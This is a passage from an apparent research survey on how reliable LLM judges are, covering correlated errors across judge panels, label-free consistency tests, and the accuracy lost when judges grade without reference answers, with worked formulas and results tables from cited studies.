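A bias of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, yet its kappa of 0.289 was the third lowest on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. The other 14 judges did not combine high stability with a large position bias, so a judge's stability doesn't show whether it is biased.

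Position bias is one of the easier errors to cancel, by showing the judge the answers in both orders. No similar swap can correct a judge that misapplies an accounting rule or scores tidy code too highly.

### One model under both protocols

Seo and colleagues used the same model for their reference-free and reference-based scores. The reference changes the model's input, but the model may have the same biases in both tasks. For example, it might give higher scores to long files with many comments, whether or not it can compare them with the authors' repository.

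Suppose the two scores, with sampling noise already averaged away, are made up as follows:

reference-based score = quality + taste

reference-free score = quality + taste + extra error

Let the three parts be independent, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the taste and 0.25 for the extra error. The reference-based score then has a variance of 1.5 and the reference-free score a variance of 1.75. Their covariance is 1.5, because they share both quality and taste. The correlation between the protocols is

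1.5 / √(1.5 × 1.75) = 0.93.

The reference-free score shares only the quality term with true quality, so its correlation with quality is

1 / √(1 × 1.75) = 0.76.

A researcher who reported the 0.93 as evidence of validity would be overstating it considerably. The overstatement also grows as the judge gets worse:

| Variance of the shared taste | Correlation between protocols | Reference-free score's correlation with quality |
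|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

A stronger taste adds variance that both scores have in common, which raises their correlation and pushes both of them further from quality.

These figures assume that the judge's taste affects its scores just as much when it sees a reference. If the reference removed that effect completely, the reference-based score would equal quality, and the correlation between the protocols would be 0.76, the same as the reference-free score's correlation with quality. A real judge probably falls between these two cases, but we can't tell where from the two sets of scores.

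### Correlation is not transitive

Human rankings can reveal an error that the judges share, but only if someone compares them directly with the reference-free score. In Paper2Code, the reference-free score has a correlation of 0.79 with the reference-based score, which has a correlation of 0.78 with the human rankings. By the earlier formula, the correlation between the reference-free score and the human rankings could still be as low as 0.23.

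The correlation between the reference-free and human scores could be anywhere from 0.23 to almost exactly 1.00. To see why, subtract the average from each set of scores and treat the result as an arrow in a space with one dimension per output. The correlation between two sets is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The two correlations with the reference-based scores, 0.79 and 0.78, correspond to angles of 37.8° and 38.7°. If the reference-free and human arrows lie on opposite sides of the reference-based one, the angle between them is 76.5°, which gives a correlation of 0.23. If they lie on the same side, the angle is less than 1°, and the correlation is almost exactly 1.00.

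At the low end of the range, the reference-free and reference-based scores agree largely because both reward features that the human experts don't value. At the high end, the reference-free judge and the experts would differ from the reference-based judge in the same places, perhaps because the reference made that judge too strict. If the reference-free score and the human rankings had nothing in common beyond what the reference-based score captures, their correlation would be 0.79 × 0.78 = 0.62.

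Among three sets of scores, two of the pairwise correlations must be very high to guarantee much about the third. If both are 0.70, the third may not even be positive. Both must be about 0.92 to guarantee that the third is at least 0.70.

### Is a different model family enough?

One precaution is to use a different model family for the reference-based scores. In the example above, suppose the second model's taste has the same variance of 0.5 but is unrelated to the first model's. The correlation between the protocols drops from 0.93 to 0.62 because the two scores no longer share a taste, while the reference-free score's correlation with quality stays at 0.76.

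This works only if the two families' tastes are unrelated. If half the variance of each taste is common to both, the correlation between the protocols is 0.77. A researcher who saw 0.77 couldn't tell how much of it came from quality.

Large comparisons suggest that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If every question had four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate models, which researchers tend to choose as judges, had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

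*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) looked at judging tasks specifically. Nine LLM judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the ChaosNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. Kohli then recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and correlated these errors between judges.

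The two pairs of judges from the same family, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had error correlations of about 0.44. Pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different families: 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.56 for Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two same-family pairs are a small sample, and family mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where the gap was 0.11. But using judges from different families did not come close to making the errors independent on either task.

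The judges tended to err in the same direction. On items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the errors were mistaken verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the dataset's items were contradictions.

A judge from a second model family is still worth using, since it costs little and removes errors that only one model makes. But a check like Seo and colleagues' with Gemini 2.5 Flash can't rule out mistakes that both models make.

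### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often go further and combine several judges into a panel, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors. If *n* judges have errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors correlates at ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With *m* independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

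m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
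| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The bottom row is close to what Yang and colleagues found for repeated samples of one Qwen3 judge. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it only roughly predicts the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often three or more judges err together.

The 0.39 row is Kohli's panel, whose nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes. Five judges would have provided 1.96 on average. Choosing only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93, because those judges' errors were more alike than the full panel's. Asking the judges to reason before answering also reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

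Unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct judgement than it would be from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Because some items are harder than others, judges tend to err on the same ones even if they share no mistaken beliefs. Kohli tried to allow for this by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulating independent judges at each level. The simulated panel reached 94% accuracy, 22 points above the real panel, and differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what makes an item hard for a language model, so the simulation may understate the role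 of difficulty. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the panel's verdicts, since the errors coincide either way.

A more serious objection is that many ChaosNLI items have no clear answer, so a "wrong" verdict might be a reasonable minority view. Kohli checked the 179 items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On these items, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67.

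The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy individually, so the panel, at 72.0%, beat a randomly chosen judge by an average of 4.5 points. It roughly matched the best single judge (71.8%), but on two related datasets it did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best judge requires gold labels, however. Without them, a panel is a sensible hedge against picking a bad judge, even if it is equivalent to far fewer than nine independent judges.

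Two more sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little to make up for the lost independence. The Dawid–Skene method, long used for human annotators, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, assuming that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, below a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that methods which assume independence can become confidently wrong, because they count a shared mistake as several separate confirmations.

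Newer methods model the dependence between judges. CARE, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues introduced in *From Many Voices to One* (2025), tries to separate true quality from shared influences on the judges, such as the length of an answer. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit but did not test them. These methods can plausibly help when some judges respond to length more than others. If every judge rewards length to the same degree, length and quality cannot be distinguished from the votes alone.

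Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, have a related method for pairwise comparisons, BT-σ. It models the probability that judge *k* prefers output *i* to output *j* as

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)),

where sᵢ is the quality of output *i* and σₖ describes the judge. A small σₖ means that the judge's preferences follow the common ranking closely, and a large one means that they are noisy. The method estimates the ranking and every σₖ together, without labels. On standard text-evaluation datasets it ranked outputs better than plain averaging did, and the judges it rated as reliable also contradicted themselves less often.

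BT-σ can find the noisy members of a panel, but it cannot detect an error that most of the panel shares. If four judges favour long answers and a fifth doesn't, the estimated ranking will favour long answers too. The fifth judge will then look unreliable, even if it is the only correct one.

### Panels that accept the same false claims

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gave the same panel the same claims with and without references. This comparison shows directly whether the reference removes shared errors. The panel had three small open models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Zhou and Lin made 300 of them false by changing a number and another 300 by replacing a name with a plausible alternative.

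Without references, the judges' errors on the false claims correlated at 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. Zhou and Lin compared how often all three judges accepted a false claim with how often this would happen if the judges erred independently. They limited this comparison to claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected, to exclude claims that might be too hard for any model.

| Type of false claim | All three accept | Expected if independent | Ratio |
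|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Changed name | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.13 |

The ratio is larger for the smaller problem because independent judges would almost never all accept a changed name. Even a few shared mistakes therefore raise the rate to many times what we would expect from independent judges.

When the same judges saw a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted any of these false claims, and the correlation between their errors fell to about zero. This test was easy, because each false claim differed from the truth by a single detail that the reference contradicted. On SciFact, a harder set of scientific claims written independently of the references, the panel unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims without references and none with them. The error correlation also fell, but it was still 0.25 when the judges saw the relevant sentences from a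 paper's abstract and 0.11 when they saw the whole abstract, so a reference evidently removes many shared errors but not all.

Larger models did not eliminate shared errors. Judging without references, a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, twice as many as the panel of smaller models.

Adding references also introduced a shared error. Zhou and Lin included a set of claims that contradicted themselves, which a careful reader can reject without looking anything up. The reference-free majority accepted 1.3% of them, while the same panel with references accepted 13.8%. Comparing each claim to its reference probably kept the judges from detecting the contradiction within the claim.

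A common way to save money is to use cheap reference-free judges and check against a reference only when they disagree. On the claims with changed numbers, this policy still accepted 20.1% of the false ones because the judges agreed that they were true. Checking every claim that the majority accepted reduced the figure to zero, at about half the cost of checking everything. Zhou and Lin tested only short factual claims with a yes-or-no answer, so the rates don't transfer to code repositories or long reports. The policy's flaw does transfer, because checking only disagreements can't uncover a mistake that every judge makes.

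### Consistency tests

Gold labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to test a judge without them. The simplest tests check whether the judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of such tests called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 comparisons per question.

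SAGE reports two numbers. The first is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers switch places. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one of those verdicts has to change, so at least one is wrong, assuming the answers have a true order. The second number is therefore the minimum number of errors the judge made, and calculating it requires no labels.

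When all six answers to a question came from the same model, an average of 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts had to be changed, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 8.9, or at least 30%. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini's minimum error rate was only 4%.

High stability and agreement do not limit how often judges can be wrong. Two judges that always preferred the longer answer, or that followed the same fixed but mistaken rubric, would be perfectly stable and always agree with each other.

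Nevertheless, more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, the SAGE measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two labelled benchmarks. However, the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models are usually both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is less informative for choosing between two strong judges. It also doesn't show what error rate to expect from a given consistency score.

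SAGE also found that a panel usually contradicted itself less than its best member did, while Kohli found that panels were no more accurate than their best member. These results are compatible because averaging several judges reduces their individual contradictions but not the errors they share.

### Item response models

Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies one to LLM judges. Each output gets a hidden quality value, and each wording of the judge's prompt gets its own thresholds for turning that value into a score. The wordings differ only in typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, so a good judge should give almost the same scores under all of them.

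The first phase of the method uses two tests that need no labels. One measures how much the judge's behaviour changes between wordings. The other computes a reliability coefficient, which is the variance of the estimated quality values divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates. Only judges that pass both tests are then compared with human scores.

The results for image evaluation show why the second phase is necessary. Seven judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, above the pass mark of 0.70, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The hidden value that the model estimates is quality as the judge measures it, and these judges apparently measured something different from what people did. They did not pass the first phase, because they failed its test for changes in wording, but the reliability coefficient alone would not have revealed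 the problem.

A low coefficient is also hard to interpret. The paper treats values below 0.70 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu objects that the coefficient also depends on how much the outputs differ. The paper's own data give this objection some support. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's replies were understandable. All seven may be poor judges of this, but it is more likely that nearly all the replies were understandable, which left few differences to detect on a yes-or-no scale.

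### Internal consistency

Zhu makes the same point about KR-20. If a checklist has K yes-or-no items, item *j* gets a yes for a share pⱼ of the answers, and the total scores have variance s², then

KR-20 = (K / (K − 1)) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²).

The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, which spreads out the total scores. Zhu's test gave 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. Zhu had built the answers from random selections of ten possible points, so the points were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.098. That weak correlation puts the coefficient at about 0.52 even if the marking is perfect.

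The judge's mistakes did not lower KR-20 because they had two opposite effects on it, which happened to cancel out. The formula has terms for the answers and for the checklist items but none for the judge, so the judge's errors end up in whichever term they resemble. Scattered errors look like noise and lower the coefficient. When Zhu simulated errors at the judge's actual rates but scattered them at random, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The real errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 in three of the 13 questions. A judge that wrongly credits several points in the same answer makes that answer look better overall, which adds to the differences between answers and raises the coefficient.

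The coefficient can therefore stay almost the same even when the judge's error rate doubles. In one pair of Zhu's simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate, because the answers the second judge graded varied more in quality.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) apply Cronbach's alpha, a close relative of KR-20, to benchmarks that use LLM judges. They compare four judges on the same benchmark, so differences between sets of answers don't distort the comparison, as Zhu acknowledges. Clustered errors can still give a worse judge a higher alpha. They also measure how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric scores explain. This is closer to a consistency test, since a judge whose verdicts don't follow from its rubric scores is not applying the rubric as intended.

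### Ruling judges out

A natural reply to these criticisms is that a check can be useful without proving a judge valid, because it can still eliminate bad judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, which describes their work on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They put five judges through label-free checks and plan to ask dental experts to grade the coach's responses only at the end. The checks uncovered responses that had been cut off partway and a judge that reported invented facts where no other judge did. They also say that passing the checks doesn't validate a judge, because judges can agree and share a bias.

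The reply holds for SAGE, because a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. It also holds for missing scores and for verdicts that change when someone adds a typo to the prompt. It is weaker for disagreement with other judges, since the lone judge that reported invented facts may have been the only one to notice them.

A low KR-20 is not enough to rule out a judge. A researcher who applied the usual pass mark of 0.70 to Zhu's answers would reject Claude Haiku 4.5, but would also reject a judge that never made a mistake. Before using such a coefficient to reject a judge, a researcher needs to know what an error-free judge would score on the same outputs, which requires gold labels.

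Gold labels also let us measure the judge's errors directly. Measured against Zhu's labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the points that an answer didn't contain and missed only 0.1% of the points it did contain. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good place to start.

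## What judges lose when the reference is withheld

With gold labels, a researcher can have the same judge evaluate the same outputs with and without the reference, then compare both sets of verdicts with the labels.

### Grading by solving

A judge can't detect that an answer conflicts with a fact it was not given and has not learned. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives an example in which a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home. An assistant retrieved three passages, then replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, because it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

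A more capable judge has the same problem unless it can supply the missing fact itself. The same paper tested three judges on claims that came with source documents. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge catches and the share of good claims it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The argument applies equally when the missing material is a reference rather than a source.

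If a question has one right answer, a judge without a reference can still work out its own answer and pass whatever matches it. This works perfectly on questions the judge can solve. On the rest, it fails every correct answer and passes every wrong answer that repeats its own mistake. If half the answers to one of these questions are correct, and the judge shares 60% of its mistakes with the models it grades (the rate that Kim and colleagues found), it will reach the right verdict on only 20% of the answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

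One objection is that checking is often easier than solving. Someone who could not have derived a result may still spot an arithmetic slip or recognise a sound method. If so, judges should do reasonably well even on questions they would have got wrong.

### Questions the judge could not answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested this objection. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench to their 160 finance questions, and six models answered all 200. Experts graded the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the experts' grades showed which questions each judge could answer itself.

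The judges worked without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. "Could" and "could not" refer to whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

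| Judge | No reference: could | No reference: could not | Own answer: could | Own answer: could not | Human reference: could | Human reference: could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
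| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

If we ignore ties, kappa in a balanced choice between two answers is twice the accuracy minus one. Without a reference, GPT-4o therefore picked the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and about 65% of the time on questions it couldn't. The objection is partly right. Checking was easier than solving, since a judge that only matched answers against its own would have scored far below chance on the second group, but it wasn't easier by enough to make the verdicts useful.

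The last column suggests that GPT-4o struggled to grade the questions it couldn't answer because it lacked the answers, not because those questions are harder to grade. With a human reference, its kappa on the same questions was 0.83. When it graded single answers as correct or incorrect, it did better with the reference on the questions it couldn't answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59).

Judges are often advised to write their own solution before grading, but whether this helps depends heavily on their ability to solve the problem. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when its solution was right and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same pattern in programming. Judges that could solve the problem overrated bad code less after committing to a solution, while a small judge that couldn't solve it did worse.

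Judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, particularly without a human reference. We would expect this if a judge compares an answer with what it would have written.

The reference helps mainly because it is correct rather than because a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with a human-written reference. Checking model-written answers therefore provides most of the benefit with less work than writing references by hand.

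The five judges all date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions of this kind, so they should grade badly on fewer of them. But their failures will still cluster on the hardest questions, which best distinguish strong systems from one another.

### A frontier judge with and without the key

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested a much stronger judge, Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 5.5, in November 2026. It also tested two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

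The questions are about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. Han and colleagues generated 755 questions from templates. Some ask for a single figure from one paper. Others ask for a count, maximum or median over many papers, a comparison of two materials, or a trend over several years. A query on a database of 45,441 experimental records computes each answer, so the gold labels don't depend on anyone's judgement.

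Six systems answered every question, which produced 4,530 answers. All six used Qwen3-14B to write the answers but differed in what the model could look up. The closed-book system relied on the model's memory alone. Four systems retrieved passages from papers, and the sixth did the same and also ran SQL queries on the database. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were correct. The SQL system got 52.6% right, the four text-retrieval systems between 13.6% and 19.6%, and the closed-book system 4.2%.

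The judges graded each answer under three conditions: with the computed answer and its allowed margin of error, with the material the system had retrieved (including its SQL queries and their results), and with just the question and answer.

| Judge | What it saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
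| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
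| | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Opus made almost no mistakes when it had the computed answer, but without it, Opus rejected nearly a third of the correct answers and accepted a ninth of the wrong ones. Its verdicts without the computed answer matched the truth 84.9% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a judge that rejected everything. Both small judges agreed with the truth more closely with the computed answer than Opus did without it.

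Opus was also very consistent. When Han and colleagues had it grade 300 answers again without the answer key, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, so more samples would have helped little.

Statistics about a whole literature are especially hard for a reference-free judge to check. The judge can't recall or work out the median efficiency of every cell made with a given method, and up to eight retrieved passages can't settle it, since the median may depend on hundreds of papers. On comparisons and trends, Opus had a kappa of at most 0.09 without the key and at least 0.90 with it. None of the conditions gave the judges the database. A judge that could run the right query would presumably do much better, but it would then be computing its own reference.

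The key also contains decisions about what the question means, such as whether the "highest efficiency" includes cells that stack two light-absorbing layers, or whether a material with two main ingredients still counts if it has a trace of a third. A judge can know the field well and still guess differently from the people who wrote the query.

Even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers when it had no material and 30.0% when it had the retrieved passages. A paper may report one efficiency for its best cell and others for control cells, so a figure from the right paper can still be the wrong answer.

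These results have some limits. The systems were weak, so most answers were wrong, and better systems would make different mistakes. Most of the batches that Opus graded contained answers from just one system, which could have affected how it graded that system, although Han and colleagues hid the system names. The questions came from templates in one narrow field. But these limits don't easily explain the gap between 0.982 and 0.557, because the same judge graded the same answers in both cases.

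### A correct average from wrong verdicts

With the retrieved material, Opus's judgements gave an accuracy of 20.8%, almost the same as the true 20.4%. Opus rejected about 310 correct answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

To see when this happens, let *p* be a system's true accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge reports an accuracy of

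*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*p*.

The errors cancel only when *pm* = (1 − *p*)*f*, which depends on how good the system is. If Opus made mistakes at the same rates on a system that was right half the time, it would report 38%, and on one that was right 80% of the time, it would report 55%. A researcher who concluded from the close match at 20% that the judge was well calibrated would badly underrate any improved system.

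The formula also implies that if *f* and *m* are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the reported accuracies keep the true order, but the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*. For Opus without the key, this factor is 0.58, so detecting a given difference takes roughly three times as many questions. For Qwen3-14B it is 0.13, so two systems that are really five points apart would look less than one point apart, and even small differences in *f* or *m* between them could reverse their order.

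Without the reference answers, Opus accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from the text-retrieval systems but 46.6% of those from the SQL system, and it put the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4% when it was really 52.6%. An exact figure from a database query may look authoritative even when the query was wrong. When Opus could see the queries, it was better at catching mistakes such as a mean in place of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the SQL system's wrong answers.

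The SQL system still ranked first despite this bias because it really was the best. Kendall's tau between Opus's ranking and the true one was 1.00 when Opus had the key, 0.87 when it had the retrieved material, and 0.73 when it had only the question and answer. A tau of 0.73 means that two pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Much of the ranking was easy because the SQL system was far ahead and the closed-book system was far behind.

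Without the key, both small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, ranked the closed-book system first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. One likely reason is that the closed-book answers came from Qwen3-14B's own memory, so a judge from the same family that checks them against what it remembers will find that they agree. The overall rankings had a tau of 0.07 for Qwen3-14B and 0.20 for Qwen3-8B, which is close to random. With the key, Qwen3-14B reached 0.73, the same as Opus without it.

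### Leniency without a reference

Removing the reference usually raises scores. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied this in three languages. They first tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts. On the subset of answers that people had graded, the changes generally agreed with the human judgements, so most of the generosity was the judge's mistake rather than the result of an overly harsh reference.

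Other studies in which judges had no reference answer find the same tendency in different kinds of work. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed runs that ended with a claim of success. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most nearly always approved the feedback, whether or not it was right.

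Scores probably rise without a reference because judges look for faults and pass whatever seems to have none, and without the reference they miss some faults. This would also explain why the gap between reference-free and reference-based scores in Paper2Code grows as the code improves. Many faults in bad code are obvious without a reference, while those left in good code are more often omissions that only a comparison would reveal.

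Judges without a reference aren't always lenient. In the solar-cell study, Opus without the key was much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, perhaps because it doubted figures it couldn't confirm. But wrong answers outnumbered correct ones four to one, so it still accepted more wrong answers than it rejected correct ones, and it overestimated accuracy. Leniency also depends on the prompt. When *More Convincing, Not More Correct* changed one word to make the instructions lenient instead of strict, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too much code to accepting far too much.

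A rise in scores also doesn't prove that the reference-free judge is wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references were too strict 66 times and too lenient only 5 times on 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete.

### Where judges lose less

The tool-calling study by Laskar and colleagues is a more favourable case. Three voice models handled customer requests by choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results with and without the correct tool call. These are the percentages that each judge marked as correct, averaged over six synthetic voices:

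| Voice model | GPT-5, with reference | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 78.8 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.1 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 76.8 |

Every score rises without the reference. The two judges' average scores rank the three models in the same order with or without it. This order also matches the one from a separate scoring program that compared the tool calls with the correct ones. Laskar and colleagues conclude that rankings are broadly stable and recommend using several judges.

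The ranking is less secure than it looks. With only three models, two random rankings would match one time in six, and when GPT-5 is the only judge, the top two models swap places without the reference. The reference also seems to reduce favouritism. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Google's own voice model 3.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, and without it the gap grew to 8.1 points.

Still, the judges lost much less here than in the solar-cell study, and the solving argument may explain why. The prompt included the conversation and the list of tools, so a capable judge could work out the right call itself. Some of the rise in scores may also come from the instructions. The reference-free instructions cover the choice of tool but don't mention the inputs, yet wrong inputs were the most common error when a model failed on speech after succeeding on text. A judge that follows the instructions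 literally could pass a booking for the wrong date.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest gain from references on general instructions. Eleven open models chose the better of two outputs on five datasets with human labels. Their average accuracy was 73.7% with the paper's best simple reference-free prompt and 79.1% with a reference written by GPT-4o. Much of this gain depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. Two earlier prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

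The gain also depended on the judge:

| Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |

A reference answer written by GPT-4o gives a weak judge a lot of new information, but a strong judge could have written most of it itself. When Shi and colleagues gave frontier judges human-edited references on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, they improved too. So the small gains that strong judges get from GPT-4o references are partly due to the quality of those references.

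Long documents show how much the type of task matters. Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them in two modes, with and without references and no rubric. Averaging their published results over the eight configurations gives these accuracies:

| Task | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the final answer to a long solution is correct | 55% | 82% |
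| Comparing research reports in plain text | 55% | 63% |
| Comparing research reports with their original formatting | 42% | 42% |
| Ranking scientific surveys by structure | 55% | 61% |
| Ranking scientific surveys by content | 58% | 54% |
| Comparing the insight of medical reviews | 52% | 50% |

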